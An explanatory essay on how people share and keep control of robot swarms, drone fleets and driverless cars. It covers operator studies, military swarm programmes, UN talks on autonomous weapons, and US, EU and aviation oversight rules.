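More operators can watch more of the swarm, but they can also give conflicting orders. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023), 52 people worked in pairs to direct 20 simulated robots. Each person drove a leader robot with its own team and saw the arena only from that robot's position. Some robots left their teams to form a radio chain between the two teams.

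The pairs had ten minutes to complete tasks that needed 1 to 12 robots. In one trial, they could send robots to each other along the chain. In the other, they had to bring both teams together for a task too large for one team. Half or slightly more of the participants could talk to their partner, while the rest could only use the interface.

| Average result | Sharing robots | No sharing |
|---|---|---|
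| Score, partners could talk | 100.4 | 106.3 |
| Score, partners could not talk | 92.3 | 99.2 |
| Distance between the teams | 1.45 m | 0.98 m |
| Workload, out of 7 | 3.59 | 3.31 |

Talking significantly improved the score, but sharing robots did not. Pairs that shared robots worked further apart, so they used more robots for the radio chain, and some participants lost time waiting for robots they had requested. But sharing reduced the distance robots travelled by about 7 per cent, and most participants found it useful.

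Miyauchi and colleagues gave each person a separate team partly because of earlier research on diffusion of responsibility. When everyone can control every robot, each operator may assume that someone else will deal with a problem. For example, two coordinators could each see a robot on the ambulance route and leave it to the other. The experiment did not measure this effect, so it does not show whether separate teams prevent it.

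Some evidence suggests that shared control reduces performance. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which operators did worse when they shared a pool of robots, and could give the same robot conflicting goals, than when each had their own robots. In the study by Patel and colleagues, 18 people worked in pairs with nine physical robots. The results favoured combining conversation with an interface that showed what the other person was doing. Participants could also lock an object to reserve it.

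In that system, the last command received takes effect. The rule is simple when all commands pass through one computer, but it can fail when robots relay them. Suppose operators at opposite ends of the 100-robot chain give different orders at the same time. The orders meet in the middle after about 25 seconds and continue along the chain, each replacing the other. After 49.5 seconds, each half of the chain is following the order from the far end. Robots could use time stamps to identify the newest order, but they would need another rule for orders given at the same moment.

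The newest order can also be the wrong one to follow. One operator may stop a robot because a child is nearby, and another who cannot see the child may restart it two seconds later. A safer rule would let any operator stop any robot, but let only the operator who stopped it, or someone who has taken over from them, restart it. Each robot should also have one named operator responsible for noticing when it needs to stop.

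## Systems in use and the rules that govern them

One person already directs several machines at once at the front in Ukraine, where the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its soldiers fly cargo drones in groups. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, is paying companies to develop software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026), for commanding mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* also covers Swarm Forge, an American test with four attack drones. Waymo's driverless taxis on American streets are a looser, civilian example of one person directing several vehicles.

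| System | The person decides | Software decides | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | The area, and how each drone flies in the final minutes | Routes, navigation and collision avoidance | The ministry whose troops use it |
| Orchestrator prototypes | The desired effect, limits, timing and priorities | What each vehicle does, and how the plan adapts | The office paying for it |
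| Swarm Forge test | The targets | How the drones carry out the attack | The company that supplied the software |
| Waymo taxis | How to answer a car's question | All the driving, including whether to use the answer | The company that runs the cars |

These organisations know how their systems divide the work, but they all have an interest in presenting the results well.

### Cargo drones in Ukraine

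The Ukrainian drones take off one after another, which suits a system where the operator has to fly each one by hand at the end of its flight. Suppose a flight takes 30 minutes and the operator controls the last three minutes. By the basic fan-out formula, one person could then keep 27/3 + 1 = 10 drones in the air, as long as they arrive three minutes apart. If five arrived together, the last would wait 12 minutes for the operator. The ministry does not say how many drones one operator flies.

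The operator keeps control of the part of the flight where a mistake is hardest to undo, and can change the delivery after seeing that soldiers have left the drop point or that someone is standing under the drone. But manual control depends on a working radio link close to the front, where jamming is a serious threat. The ministry says secure communications keep the drones on course, but it does not say what a drone does if the link fails just before the operator takes over.

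The reported doubling of deliveries within a month comes from the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly. The size of the gain is hard to judge without the number of deliveries before and after, or the number of drones lost. The ministry and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, are now working to extend the system to more units.

### The Orchestrator challenge

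The US Defense Innovation Unit launched the Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards. The software should turn speech, text or touch into commands for vehicles from different makers. The stages get increasingly difficult, and companies that fail one drop out.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the human must be someone who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". In the same statement, he said the military wanted to act faster. These aims can conflict, because acting faster leaves the operator less time to understand each decision.

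Breaking Defense quotes one of the orders that the software should be able to carry out, which tells the vehicles to hold their position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't specify whether the vehicles should then report the threat, follow it or attack it. The software also has to decide what counts as a threat. An operator who wanted only a report would need to see the software's interpretation before anything crossed the line.

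According to the guidance for companies, the software must work when the radio link comes and goes, and must show communications realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is easier to test than whether the operator clearly understands the mission. Testers could cut the link to 12 of 30 vehicles without warning, then ask the operator which ones would obey a stop order. To test understanding, they could pause a mission and ask the operator what each group is doing and why.

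On 19 November 2026, the department announced progress in the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats an official's statement that the new capabilities reduce operators' workload, but gives no measurements, such as how many vehicles one person directed or how often the software misread an order. The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends.

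Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to use the software without special training. The OFFSET exercise is weak evidence that this is possible, because both of its commanders had helped develop the system.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could affect who becomes an operator. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the armed services are creating new career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, which could give operators more training and experience. The command's approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about producing uncrewed systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. It does not mention human control, but the department sets its rules for that in a separate directive.

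### Who chose the targets?

In the Swarm Forge test on 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three expendable drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software.

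Both descriptions could be true if the operator marked the tanks in advance and the leader drone then recognised them. They would lead to different results if the leader drone saw a fourth vehicle that looked like a tank. The drones should leave it alone if they may attack only what the operator designated, but they might attack it if the leader drone chooses the targets. The destruction of three tanks is consistent with both descriptions, so a test of human control should include an object that the operator did not select.

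### What 43 cars per assistant means

We can tell little about workload from Waymo's figure of about 43 cars per remote assistant unless we know how often the cars request help. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer. An assistant would be busy all the time if each car made one request every 21.5 minutes. To keep the assistant's workload below the 70 per cent limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, each car could make no more than about one request every 31 minutes.

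An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars have the same problem at once. If a power cut switched off traffic lights across a city and 300 cars requested help at the same time, 70 assistants would answer the first 70, and the last cars would wait about two minutes. A company therefore needs either enough staff for such events or cars that can handle them without help.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

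The main international talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A whole swarm and its software could therefore count as one system, and the rules would then apply to the swarm's behaviour as well as to each drone.

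The experts also had to settle when a person has chosen a target. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguishes a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, from a category within which the system selects the objects to attack. A commander who sends a swarm against a particular column of tanks has chosen a specific group, but an order to attack any tanks in a valley leaves the selection of individual targets to the swarm.

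The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer could not exclude a swarm from the definition by calling it a reconnaissance system if it can also select and attack targets.

### What the UN text asks of people

ThePrint reports that the draft discussed in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that these weapons comply with the laws of war. That wording does not include the term "meaningful human control". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published a programme for the experts' final session that lists a side event with "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

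Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two more specific measures from the draft, which would allow only a human to change a system's target and mission parameters and require that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the system. It also wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgment and control.

Under the rule on parameters, a swarm could not decide by itself to search for targets in the next valley. But the rule restricts a swarm only as much as the parameters do, and parameters can be as broad as "Attack any military vehicle in this region during the next week," which leaves many decisions to the machines. The power to deactivate a swarm also needs a time limit, because a stop order can be slow to reach every robot.

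According to the UN transcript, Türkiye's representative interpreted the text as still allowing systems to act autonomously within parameters that a human had already authorised, including to navigate and protect themselves. Türkiye believed the references to judgment and control should not require "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use. This interpretation could allow a single operator to direct a swarm, but it does not specify how much that operator must understand.

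*Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft's principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control". This idea fits the way people share control of a swarm, as long as each person's responsibility matches their authority.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, recommends stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Such objects include tanks but not a school that soldiers are using as a headquarters, even though that use may make the school a lawful target for other weapons. Under these rules, software would not have to make some of the judgments that depend most on context.

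None of these proposals limits how many weapons one person may supervise.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The CCW's review conference was to make the next decision in Geneva in November.

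Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement. The CCW has fewer than 130 members, so some of those countries have no vote at the conference. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign had counted 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

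The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters accepted "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still said states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

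States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The dispute over binding rules

Supporters of a treaty want limits in place before autonomous weapons become routine. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Human Rights Watch fears that such weapons could misidentify targets and leave nobody accountable for an unlawful attack.

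Türk's second prohibition could affect swarms in particular, because their group behaviour is hard to predict. How much it covered would depend on how "adequately" was interpreted. A requirement to predict every drone's path would ban almost any decentralised swarm, while a requirement to predict only where the swarm could go and what it could attack might allow many swarms with firm limits.

The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards, its reasons were that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes, and would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratify a treaty and those that do not. In the paper, the United States also argues that nobody has established that autonomous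 weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Russia, India and Turkey support the American preference for something closer to guidelines.

The argument about civilians gives some support to letting a weapon guide itself to a target its operator has chosen, because a weapon that can recognise the chosen tank may be less likely to hit the house next door than one that cannot. It gives much less support to letting one person release a hundred weapons that choose their own targets, because the risk then also depends on whether that person can notice a wrong choice in time.

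The speed of non-binding rules is an advantage when technology changes quickly, but reaching consensus on them can also be slow, as years of talks have shown. Each state can also ignore non-binding rules when they become inconvenient. A treaty could make general duties binding and leave technical details to guidance that states update more often, much like the mixed instrument that supporters proposed in Geneva.

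Løvold concludes that states wanting firm rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated a separate treaty in 1997 after the CCW failed to agree on one. Most countries joined, but the United States and Russia did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members but leave out some of the largest arms producers.

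### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the American military's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

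This standard has a practical advantage for swarms. A commander who has an hour before launch to choose the area, time and permitted targets may exercise better judgment than one who has six seconds to approve each strike. Its weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. One careful decision before launching a hundred drones might satisfy the standard, even if the situation changes mid-flight.

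Under the directive's firmer requirements, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

Weapons that attack only targets or specific groups of targets selected by an operator count as semi-autonomous and do not need that review. This is why the conflicting accounts of the Swarm Forge test matter. A future version that attacked only the tanks an operator had designated could avoid the review, but the review would normally apply if the leader drone chose the targets.

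The directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the directive's definitions need an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

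The Act lists software that sets priorities for sending out emergency services as a high-risk use. A program that decides which damaged building rescuers search first could fall into this category. If it did, the coordinator would have a legal basis for demanding to see how the program had interpreted "school first".

The Act has less direct effect on drones and cars as products, which it largely leaves to the EU's aviation and vehicle laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's oversight standards into account when they write new rules under those laws. The operator of a delivery fleet therefore has to look beyond Article 14 for the rules on human oversight.

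*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. But it requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can therefore write a number into an oversight rule when they think a decision is serious enough. A fixed limit on robots per person would be harder to justify, because the number one person can control varies widely with the robots and the task.

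### One pilot and many aircraft

Under Part 107, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's main rule for small drones, a person may not pilot more than one drone at a time. An operator can apply for a waiver by showing that the flight will be safe. Companies that put on light shows with hundreds of drones fly under such waivers.

Drone deliveries beyond the pilot's sight need separate approval. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule for such flights, Part 108. It would place responsibility mainly on the company, with a supervisor in charge of the whole operation and flight coordinators who monitor highly automated drones. This approach would suit large fleets better than a rule written for one pilot with one aircraft, but it would make the company's staffing and software choices more important.

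Aviation rules mainly protect people in the air and on the ground. A drone can satisfy them by keeping to its airspace, avoiding other aircraft and landing safely, even if it delivers a parcel to the wrong house or searches the wrong building. Permission to fly many drones is therefore weak evidence that one person can make them all carry out their tasks. In a light show, engineers fix every path before take-off, so the operator has little to interpret during the flight, whereas a search team's drones have to respond to whatever they find.
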